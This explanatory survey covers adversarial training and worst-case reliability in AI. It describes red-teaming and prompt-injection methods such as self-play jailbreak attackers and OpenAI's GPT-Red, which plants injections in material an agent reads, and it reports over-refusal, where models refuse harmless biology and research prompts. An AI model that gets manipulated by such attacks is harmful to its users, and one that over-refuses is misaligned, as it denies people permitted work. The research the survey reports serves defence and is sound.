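The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that if a powerful AI system could quickly do irreversible damage, a guarantee about its average performance on the training data is not enough. The system also has to avoid disaster in unfamiliar conditions and in very unlikely cases. Christiano thought developers could not, and need not, completely rule out erratic behavior in new situations. He was more worried about systems that stay competent but pursue a goal nobody intended.

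Christiano saw adversarial training as one of three ways to prevent such failures, and hoped that a combination might be enough. The second was verification, or proving that no input makes the system behave badly. This is extremely hard for large networks, and it requires a precise definition of bad behaviour. The third was using transparency tools to look inside a network for signs of how it might fail. Christiano argued that a network can pursue a goal competently only by using abilities it exercised in training, so researchers should be able to find the relevant computation during training. But he warned that repeatedly training away visible failures may leave developers with failures they can't detect.

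The basic difficulty with adversarial training is that the adversary has to find every kind of failure, because a deployed system only has to run into one that was missed. Christiano imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then uncover about 24 failures, and doubling the search would add only one more. A million copies of the system, running for a year and encountering failures at the same rate, would find about 20 that the search had missed.

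Developers can make the adversary's job easier by giving it transparency tools, more computing power, or control over part of the network's internal computation. That control needs limits, because an adversary that can change the computation freely can make any system fail. Critics replied that this approach might work, but that developers would struggle to tell whether it had worked.

### Training against an opponent

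The usual formulation is a game between a policy $\pi$ and an adversary $\nu$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}[Z(\pi,\nu)]$$

The game is zero-sum, since the adversary loses whatever the policy gains. The trainer holds the adversary fixed and improves the policy for a number of updates, then holds the policy fixed and improves the adversary, and repeats.

These alternating updates may not settle down. If a guard can watch only one of two doors and always watches the left, a thief does best by trying the right. The guard then moves to the right door, the thief switches to the left, and so on. In the stable solution, each picks a door at random with equal odds, but updates that respond only to the opponent's latest behaviour can keep cycling without reaching it.

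Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots in this way. While a robot tried to walk or balance, the adversary pushed it at chosen points, such as the feet. The idea was that errors in a simulator act like unexpected forces. Extra friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. A robot that withstands well-aimed pushes should therefore also cope if the designer got the friction wrong. In a task with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction the cart was already going, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole upright.

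Pinto and colleagues present the method as a substitute for CVaR, with the limit on the adversary's force in place of the risk level. When the limit is zero, training is ordinary, and as it rises, the policy learns from worse runs. But no formula converts the limit into a percentage of runs. If the limit is too high, the adversary always wins and the policy has nothing to learn from.

Robots trained against the adversary generally kept higher returns than those trained without it when the team changed their mass or the friction of the ground. In undisturbed runs, their returns were little or no lower. The table gives the average return in those runs for the best policy from each method.

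| Robot | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a known weakness of the method. The adversary can learn faster than the policy, which makes its pushes too aggressive and the training unstable. The paper addresses this by using the ratio of the policy's total cost to the total squared force as the score. The adversary then gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises faster than the square of the force.

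### Learning where to look

An adversary that learns by trial and error needs to make the policy fail sometimes, and a reliable policy rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used fewer than 300,000 runs to train a simulated humanoid to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 runs. Testing it on 300,000 random runs, more than were used in training, would still have a 7% chance of finding no falls.

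They solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same policy. Early in training the humanoid fell much more often, and the team had already recorded those falls. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability $f(x)$ that a run fails from starting condition $x$, such as a particular pose. To search for failures, the algorithm draws thousands of starting conditions, which takes almost no compute, and runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the policy fails.

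For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the median number of runs needed to find a fall from 110,000 with random search to 33, and the time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, the median dropped from 1,000 runs to 5. A simpler search, which retried the conditions that had caused failures in training, often worked well too. But for one humanoid it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed in others.

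A search that favours dangerous conditions overstates the failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. Uesato and colleagues accept each candidate condition with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ and give its failures a weight of $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. Over $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{m}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}},$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over conditions at their natural frequency. With 15,000 runs, the estimate for the humanoid was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Random testing needed 510,000 runs for the same accuracy.

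The search relies on weaker policies failing in similar ways to the final one. If the final policy fails in a new way, the predictor may assign that failure a very low risk. The search will then rarely test for it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

The paper is mainly about testing, but it also reports that training the driving policy on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test cut its failure rate about twentyfold. The team chose the harder tracks by hand, which required already knowing what made driving difficult.

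### Human attackers

A simulator can detect a crash automatically, but detecting many failures in language takes human judgement. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) therefore used human attackers. A language model generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. The team counted every injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure.

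The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction. Contractors then wrote examples that fooled it, GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more, and the team retrained the classifier on the results. In the final round, one tool showed contractors which words most affected the classifier's score. Another suggested replacements for any word they clicked, listing first those that lowered the score most. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find a failure.

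| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time in both cases and had no measurable effect on the quality of the stories. Readers preferred filtered to unfiltered sentences 49.3% of the time before adversarial training and 49.4% after, where 50% means no difference. The filter could be very strict because another sentence could be generated whenever one was blocked. It blocked anything with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, which included a quarter of harmless examples. A system that must act immediately may not be able to try again.

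On ordinary story text, however, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could easily have failed to detect a severalfold improvement. In September 2022, Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a reassessment by Ziegler, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated blatant failures. One colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage that contained a gruesome death but that the classifier rated as 0.10% likely to describe an injury.

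Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a hint that someone was injured the day before, because their instructions rewarded low classifier scores rather than severity. They also reused tactics that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tools. Ziegler recommended training on the worst failures and retraining after every small batch of attacks, so that attackers would have to keep finding new tactics.

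### Attackers and defenders that learn together

With a language model as the attacker, retraining can happen after every batch. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both sides. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has four steps:

1. As attacker, the model rewrites a request. It disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
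2. As defender, the same model answers the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.
4. The defender earns reward for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker earns the opposite. Reinforcement learning then updates the model for both roles.

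The attacker also loses reward if its rewriting turns a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. They assume that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero by refusing. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches equilibrium, and "safely" means whatever the reward model scores as safe. However, the improvements held up when the team tested the models with different judges.

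Training the attacker and defender together also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate from 74% to 37% on WildJailbreak and from 13% to 6% on HarmBench.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe. They also argue that a zero-sum game is too easy for the attacker, which can win by getting the defender to write nonsense. Their method, AdvGame, trains separate models and rewards the attacker only for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. A judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each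 one.

The table gives their results in percent. The attack columns show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge, and Arena-Hard tests answers to difficult user requests.

| Model | Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 55.5 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 71.9 | 52.2 |
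| | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 33.6 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 69.1 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models much harder to attack without reducing these measures of ability, although the Llama model refused more harmless requests. The comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam on Llama, because Paulus and colleagues trained that version themselves. In their test, its score on AlpacaEval 2, a measure of conversational quality, fell from 29.9 to 13.1, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 24.7 to 21.4 in their own version.

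Letting the attacker keep learning helped, but other design choices mattered more. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the Qwen attacker from getting better at attacking, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5% when training answers came from the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions, perhaps because each side then overfitted to the other's latest changes.

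Several papers from early 2026 vary the set-up. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes each model in turn while the other learns. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) returns to a single model and uses an adjustable weight to balance its attack and defence rewards. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as a third player, on the grounds that a fixed judge cannot supervise reliably for long.

OpenAI has applied self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, trained with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. In each round, an AI agent gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and the attacker may change one piece of outside material that the agent will read. The attacker tests drafts on the agent and revises them before submitting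 a final version, which automatic checks reject if it breaks the rules. The attacker earns reward if the agent does what the attack intends, and the agent earns reward for ignoring the attack and finishing its task.

When the team tried this with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. So they trained the attacker against many defenders at once, which rewarded it for finding each defender's weaknesses. The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found more successful attacks than human testers had on the same scenarios.

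OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded in scenarios that were not part of training. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on types of attack and task that they had kept out of training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in every test and 89% in the best one, though because of grading errors, even a perfect model would have scored below 100% on some tests. On one hard category of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole gain.

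These are large improvements, but they fall well short of Christiano's standard. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 17 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should find it harder, because the test left out the other safeguards around a deployed model.

### Mixing ordinary and adversarial data

Adversarial examples change the average that training maximises. If a fraction $q$ of the examples comes from the adversary, the objective becomes

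$$(1-q)\,J_{\text{ordinary}}(\pi)+q\,J_{\text{adversarial}}(\pi).$$

Policy A averages 94 on ordinary runs and −500 when the adversary supplies its trigger, so its average is $94-594q$ when a fraction $q$ of runs are adversarial. Policy B scores 90 either way. Training therefore favours B once $q$ exceeds about 0.7%, and adding more attacks doesn't change the choice. In a neural network the balance shifts more gradually, because ordinary and adversarial examples compete for the same weights and training time. Adversarial examples replaced about 11% of the original data used to train Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier, with no measurable loss of quality.

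Liu and colleagues directly measured how mixing in ordinary data affects Qwen2.5-14B. This data was 30,000 requests answered by the original model, and training on it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The table compares self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, each with and without the ordinary data. The attack columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two collections, and higher AlpacaEval 2 scores are better.

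| Training | WildGuardTest attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9 | 74.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 22.5 |
| Fixed attacks + ordinary data | 12.2 | 50.5 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 21.0 |
| Self-play + ordinary data | 8.0 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 37.7 |

Adding ordinary data to self-play restored the model's conversational quality but raised the success rate of attacks by more than a third on both collections. Self-play gave better protection than fixed attacks did, with or without the ordinary data.

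The model in the last row does not reason privately before it attacks or answers, unlike the other self-play versions. It kept its conversational quality without any ordinary data, and fewer attacks succeeded than with the mixture. The loss of quality must therefore depend on how the model learns to respond as well as on the share of adversarial data. Removing the private reasoning worked badly on Llama models, which then refused about half of the harmless requests in one test.

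The proportion of harmful requests in training matters too. Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC* both use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so that the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. But harmful requests are far rarer in real use. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. In an even mix, a request with this phrase has a 95% chance of being harmful. If only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 2%, so a model that has learned the first figure will greatly overestimate the chance of harm in real use.

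Wallace and colleagues reduce the conflict by placing attacks inside ordinary tasks. The agent gets a reward only if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task, so a single example trains both abilities. An agent that stops working whenever something looks suspicious gets no reward.

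## How much average performance protection of the tail costs

Maintaining Self-RedTeam's conversational quality meant giving up some protection against attacks, but Pinto and colleagues' simulated HalfCheetah got higher reward after training against an adversary, even in undisturbed runs. These results are compatible because protecting against worst cases can't raise average performance above that of the best possible policy, but it can improve the policies that real training produces, which may fall short of that best.

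If a policy already has the highest achievable average, adding a second goal can't raise that average and may lower it. But training usually stops short of this maximum, because data or computing time runs out or the search gets stuck. Training to improve the tail can then produce a policy with both a better average and a better tail. The average performance lost by protecting the tail therefore depends on the task and on how far the original training fell short of the maximum.

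### The frontier between A and B

On a graph with the mean on the horizontal axis and 5% CVaR on the vertical axis, policy B is at (90, 90) and policy A is at (94, −20). The coin toss between them that met the 0.5% cap on failures is at (92, 31). If A gets a random share $w$ of the runs, the mean is $90+4w$ and, for $w$ up to about 96%, the 5% CVaR is $90-118w$, so each extra point of mean lowers the CVaR by about 30 points. Except when A gets almost all the runs, changing the mix can improve one measure only by worsening the other, so these mixes form a frontier.

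A third policy, C, is poorly trained and scores 80 in 98% of runs and −500 in the other 2%. Its mean is 68.4 and its 5% CVaR is −152. C lies inside the frontier, and replacing it with either A or B improves both measures.

Better information can move the frontier. Suppose all of A's failures happen in a recognisable situation that occurs in 10% of runs, and A fails 10% of the time there. A policy that acts like B in this situation and like A elsewhere has a mean of 99 and a 5% CVaR of 90. It beats A on both measures, and B's users lose nothing by switching to it.

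### Accuracy against robustness

Most of the theory comes from image classification, where the average is ordinary accuracy and the worst case is accuracy after an adversary has slightly altered each input. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some tasks force a choice between the two. In their example, a classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from $d+1$ numbers:

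$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }0.95\\-y&\text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first number matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. With $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

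The adversary may change every number by up to $2\eta$. If $d$ is 10,000, $2\eta$ is 0.06, which is far too little to obscure $x_1$ but enough to move the mean of every weak number from +0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak numbers then nearly always points to the wrong label.

No classifier can avoid this problem. An attacked example whose $x_1$ is correct looks the same as an ordinary example of the opposite label whose $x_1$ is wrong. Those ordinary examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the attacked lookalikes correctly, and since these are 95% of attacked examples, its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary examples has an accuracy under attack of at most $19\delta$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95%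 accurate both on ordinary examples and under attack. More data doesn't remove the tradeoff, because it comes from the task itself.

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of real images do not. The distance between two images here is the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is always right, even when an adversary moves an image by less than $r$. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image collections, after setting aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

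The table also shows the results of training. The last four columns give accuracy in percent. TRADES is a robust training method that penalises a network when its output changes sharply near a training image.

| Images | Attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, attacked | TRADES | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.5 | 86.0 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
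| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 96.7 | 1.5 | 94.1 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 86.4 | 49.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 90.8 | 82.3 |

Images from different classes were at least three times the attack size apart, and twice is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Robust training still lost up to 7.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the loss to overfitting. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 results use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES from 85.6% to 86.4% on ordinary images and from 46.6% to 49.0% under attack, as expected if the network was still inside the frontier.

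However, the classifier in the proof relies on the distance to every possible member of each class, which nobody knows. The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but gives little indication of how much data it would take to find one. Classes in other datasets are also less cleanly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured 13 datasets and found near-identical examples with different labels in five of them. Separating the classes in the worst of these would have required removing 32% of the examples.

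Tsipras and colleagues' own experiments fit both claims. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. A policy can also face a real conflict between average and worst-case performance. In Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, the shortcut has a higher average return because the guard is usually absent, and more training will not change that.

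### Scores across risk levels

Liu and colleagues tested language models at risk levels other than the one they were trained for. They used Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse method to train separate versions of Pythia-70M, then measured CVaR at several levels. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Measure | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.5 | Trained at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
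| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Safety | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.75 | 5.57 |
| Safety | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 9.10 | 8.74 |
| Toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.174 | −0.292 |
| Toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.083 | −0.094 |

On the film reviews, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 appears to trade broader performance for tail performance, gaining 0.37 in the tail and losing 0.10 on the broader measure. But results varied among the five training runs at each level, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The gain is a little over twice its standard error, and the loss could easily be chance. On the safety task, the model trained at 0.1 scored better on both measures. A model trained at 0.9 should be close to the best possible on the worst 80% of answers, so the 0.9 model on this task probably stopped well short of its optimum.

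The exact numbers are hard to trust. On the film-review task, the worst 60% of answers from the model trained at 0.9 average 0.69, and the worst 80% average 0.89. If both figures came from the same answers, the answers in the worst 80% but not the worst 60% would have to average 1.49, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. Liu and colleagues' results for larger models add little. On the safety task, every score for the 2.8-billion-parameter versions, at all five training levels, is exactly 0.05 above the score for the 70-million-parameter versions, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce.

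The 80% measure also leaves out the best fifth of answers, so it can't show how the plain mean changed. It wouldn't detect damage to fluency, such as the 4% to 7% rise in perplexity that Chaudhary and colleagues found.

### Lost reasoning

Safety training can also damage abilities unrelated to safety, a loss called the safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length before answering. They trained the model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses in one dataset were a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning.

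| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this two-stage process. But another model, LIMO-32B, got worse on both measures when they trained it on SafeChain. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell by 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The models may have forgotten some of what they had learned because the safety stage contained no reasoning problems.

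A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only one point on the science questions, perhaps because SafeChain's responses came from a related DeepSeek model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other ways to reduce the loss, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods reduced the loss but did not remove it.

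Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to removing it. They train on safety and reasoning problems together and compute two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0,2)$. For very small steps, the safety part of the update can't reduce the reasoning score. Larger steps can, but Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the total reduction that depends on the squares of the step sizes.

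On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Five competing methods lowered the five-test average to between 60.0 and 63.5. On smaller and larger versions of the model, the five-test average rose slightly. But the seven-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

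Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop from the starting model's score. This can understate the performance lost to safety training when the training also includes reasoning problems. If those problems alone would have raised the score by three points and the combined training leaves it unchanged, safety training has cancelled a three-point gain, but the measured tax is zero.

### Refusals of harmless requests

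Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The first version of Sun and colleagues' model refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests, while the original model refused 4.7%. When they added harmless examples to training, the rate fell to 22.3%, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1. The three over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that look suspicious, so refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use.

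*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones ($r=-0.032$). If every developer had reached the same frontier, models that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. Only a few models were on the frontier, meaning that no other model had lower rates of both errors. One of the most cautious, Llama-3-8B, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and refused 11.1% of harmless ones. Most developers could apparently reduce at least one kind of error without increasing the other. But comparing different models doesn't show what happens when one developer makes one model stricter.

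In recent models, protecting the tail reduces average performance mainly in a few subjects. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) measured refusal rates of 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harmless research prompts, although there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times.

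Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in one broad index, mostly science questions. If the weaker model scored 10 points lower on those tasks, the overall average would drop by only 0.8 points. But another tester found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist could find it almost useless.

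### Certifying a gain in both

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, devised a test for whether a replacement improves both the average and the tail. They used Claude Opus 5 to write heuristics, short programs that make decisions such as which computing jobs to accept. For each workload $I$, they run the existing heuristic $H$ and the replacement $H'$ and record the difference in cost:

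$$\Delta(I)=H'(I)-H(I)$$

A negative difference is an improvement. The paired CVaR is the average of the worst (highest) 5% of these differences. If it is negative, the average of all the differences must be negative too, because it can't be higher than the average of the worst 5%.

The result for the tail follows from the rule that CVaR never exceeds the sum of its parts. With $\mathrm{OPT}$ as the lowest possible cost of each workload,

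$$\mathrm{CVaR}(H'-\mathrm{OPT})\le\mathrm{CVaR}(H-\mathrm{OPT})+\mathrm{CVaR}(\Delta).$$

If the last term is negative, the replacement's worst shortfalls from the optimum are smaller on average than the old heuristic's. Checking this doesn't require calculating the optimum, which could take hours for a single workload.

The test is strict. Replacing policy C with B passes, since B scores at least 10 points more in every run. Replacing A with B improves the tail by 110 points but lowers the average. It fails because B scores 10 points less in 99% of runs, so the worst 5% of differences are all losses. The test can also reject replacing C with A, which improves both the mean and CVaR, if A's failures fall on runs where C would have succeeded.

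Karimi and colleagues use about 28,000 new workloads to estimate the distribution of differences to within about one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Very bad results could go undetected within that percentage point, so the calculation also needs an upper limit on how much worse the replacement could ever be. That percentage point makes up a fifth of the worst 5%, so a loose limit can easily prevent certification.

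The researchers also had Claude write heuristics with paired CVaR as the target, and compared them with heuristics written to improve the average. The table gives changes relative to the existing heuristic's average cost.

| Task | Target | Average improvement | Average of worst 5% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting GPU requests | Mean | 29.8% | 9.2% worse |
| | Paired CVaR | 12.3% | 6.0% better |
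| Packing virtual machines | Mean | About 7.5% | 3.9% better |
| | Paired CVaR | 8.5% | 4.9% better |
| Placing servers | Mean | 4.7% | 0.7% worse |
| | Paired CVaR | 7.8% | 0.6% better |

On the last two tasks, optimizing for the tail gave a better average than optimizing for the average. The search for the best average must have stopped before finding the better heuristics available to it. On the first task, the two goals do conflict. Requests arrive one at a time, and a heuristic can turn down low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. This works well when many more requests arrive but leaves capacity unused when the stream ends early, and the length of the stream isn't known in advance.

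Across seven tasks with five attempts each, 24 of the 35 heuristics passed the test, though all five failed on one task. No new heuristic could pass on an eighth task, because the existing one was already optimal on at least 35.5% of workloads. No replacement can improve on those, so the worst 5% of differences can't be negative.

### Choosing the balance

When average performance and protection against worst-case failures conflict, someone has to choose a trade-off, and the choice depends first on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one every 20 years on average. An AI agent that met the same target per task, but carried out 100 million tasks a day, would have one every ten days. A developer should therefore set the acceptable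 failure rate per run by dividing the total number of tolerable failures by the expected number of runs. Other industries set different limits, and Rabanser and colleagues give a probability of dangerous failure of around 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest level of industrial safety systems.

A CVaR risk level has to match the failure rate. The 5% level used in many experiments works for policy A because A fails in 1% of runs. If A failed once in 100,000 runs, its 5% CVaR would be 99.9 and the objective would rank it above B. B would rank higher only at risk levels below 0.06%. A developer who worries about failures that rare needs a much smaller $\alpha$ or a separate cap on failures.

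The more severe a failure would be, the more average performance is worth giving up to prevent it. B's caution is worthwhile only if a failure scores below −900, the break-even point. More false alarms are also acceptable when the possible harm is greater. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, knowing that the filters would block some harmless work. Anthropic also improved the filters, so they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

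If an operator can easily undo a failure, preventing it may not be worth the loss in average performance. Suppose restoring a backup turns A's −500 into −50. A's mean rises to 98.5, which is 8.5 points above B's instead of 4. An agent can therefore work quickly on files with backups and ask for approval before it deletes anything permanently. This reduces average performance less than making the agent cautious everywhere, as does the policy that acts like B only in the dangerous situation.

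It also matters who bears the failures. If A fails the same 1% of users every time, the other 99% gain 10 points each over B, while each of the rest loses 590. The average offsets the losses with the gains, even though the users who gain don't compensate those who lose. And if failures harm bystanders, a company that measures only its own returns won't count them, so the limit has to come from a regulator or from a cost the company must pay.

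### Measuring the cost

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. To measure how much protecting the tail lowers average performance, researchers would need to train the same starting model with several different weights on the tail, using the same data and amount of compute, and report the plain mean as well as the tail. They would then have to repeat the comparison with more compute. If the model trained only on the mean eventually overtakes the others on the mean, their earlier lead came from unfinished training. The gap in the mean that remains with the most compute is the best estimate of the reduction.

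Karimi and colleagues' packing task would be a cheap place to start, because each search had a budget of $30. For language models, researchers would also need a version of the model trained on the same reasoning problems without any safety data, and a sample of ordinary requests to measure how often users get needless refusals. If the results were as spread out as those Liu and colleagues report on film reviews, researchers would also need about 100 training runs at each risk level for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10.

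## Whether training can correct failures rarer than its samples

Measuring an average takes far less data than measuring a rare failure. If a developer runs a policy 10,000 times and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, because a policy with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 runs without failing. At that rate, a billion runs would contain about 300,000 failures. In general, $n$ runs without a failure rule out only rates above about $3/n$. To show that a billion runs would contain fewer than one failure on average, the developer would need about three billion runs without a failure.

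A penalty, cap or CVaR objective can't directly correct a failure that never occurs in training. Training may still make such a failure less likely by correcting more common failures with the same cause. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted more than half of the attacks of types that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But ordinary testing can't confirm this reduction if the failure is too rare to occur in the tests.

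### How much data CVaR needs

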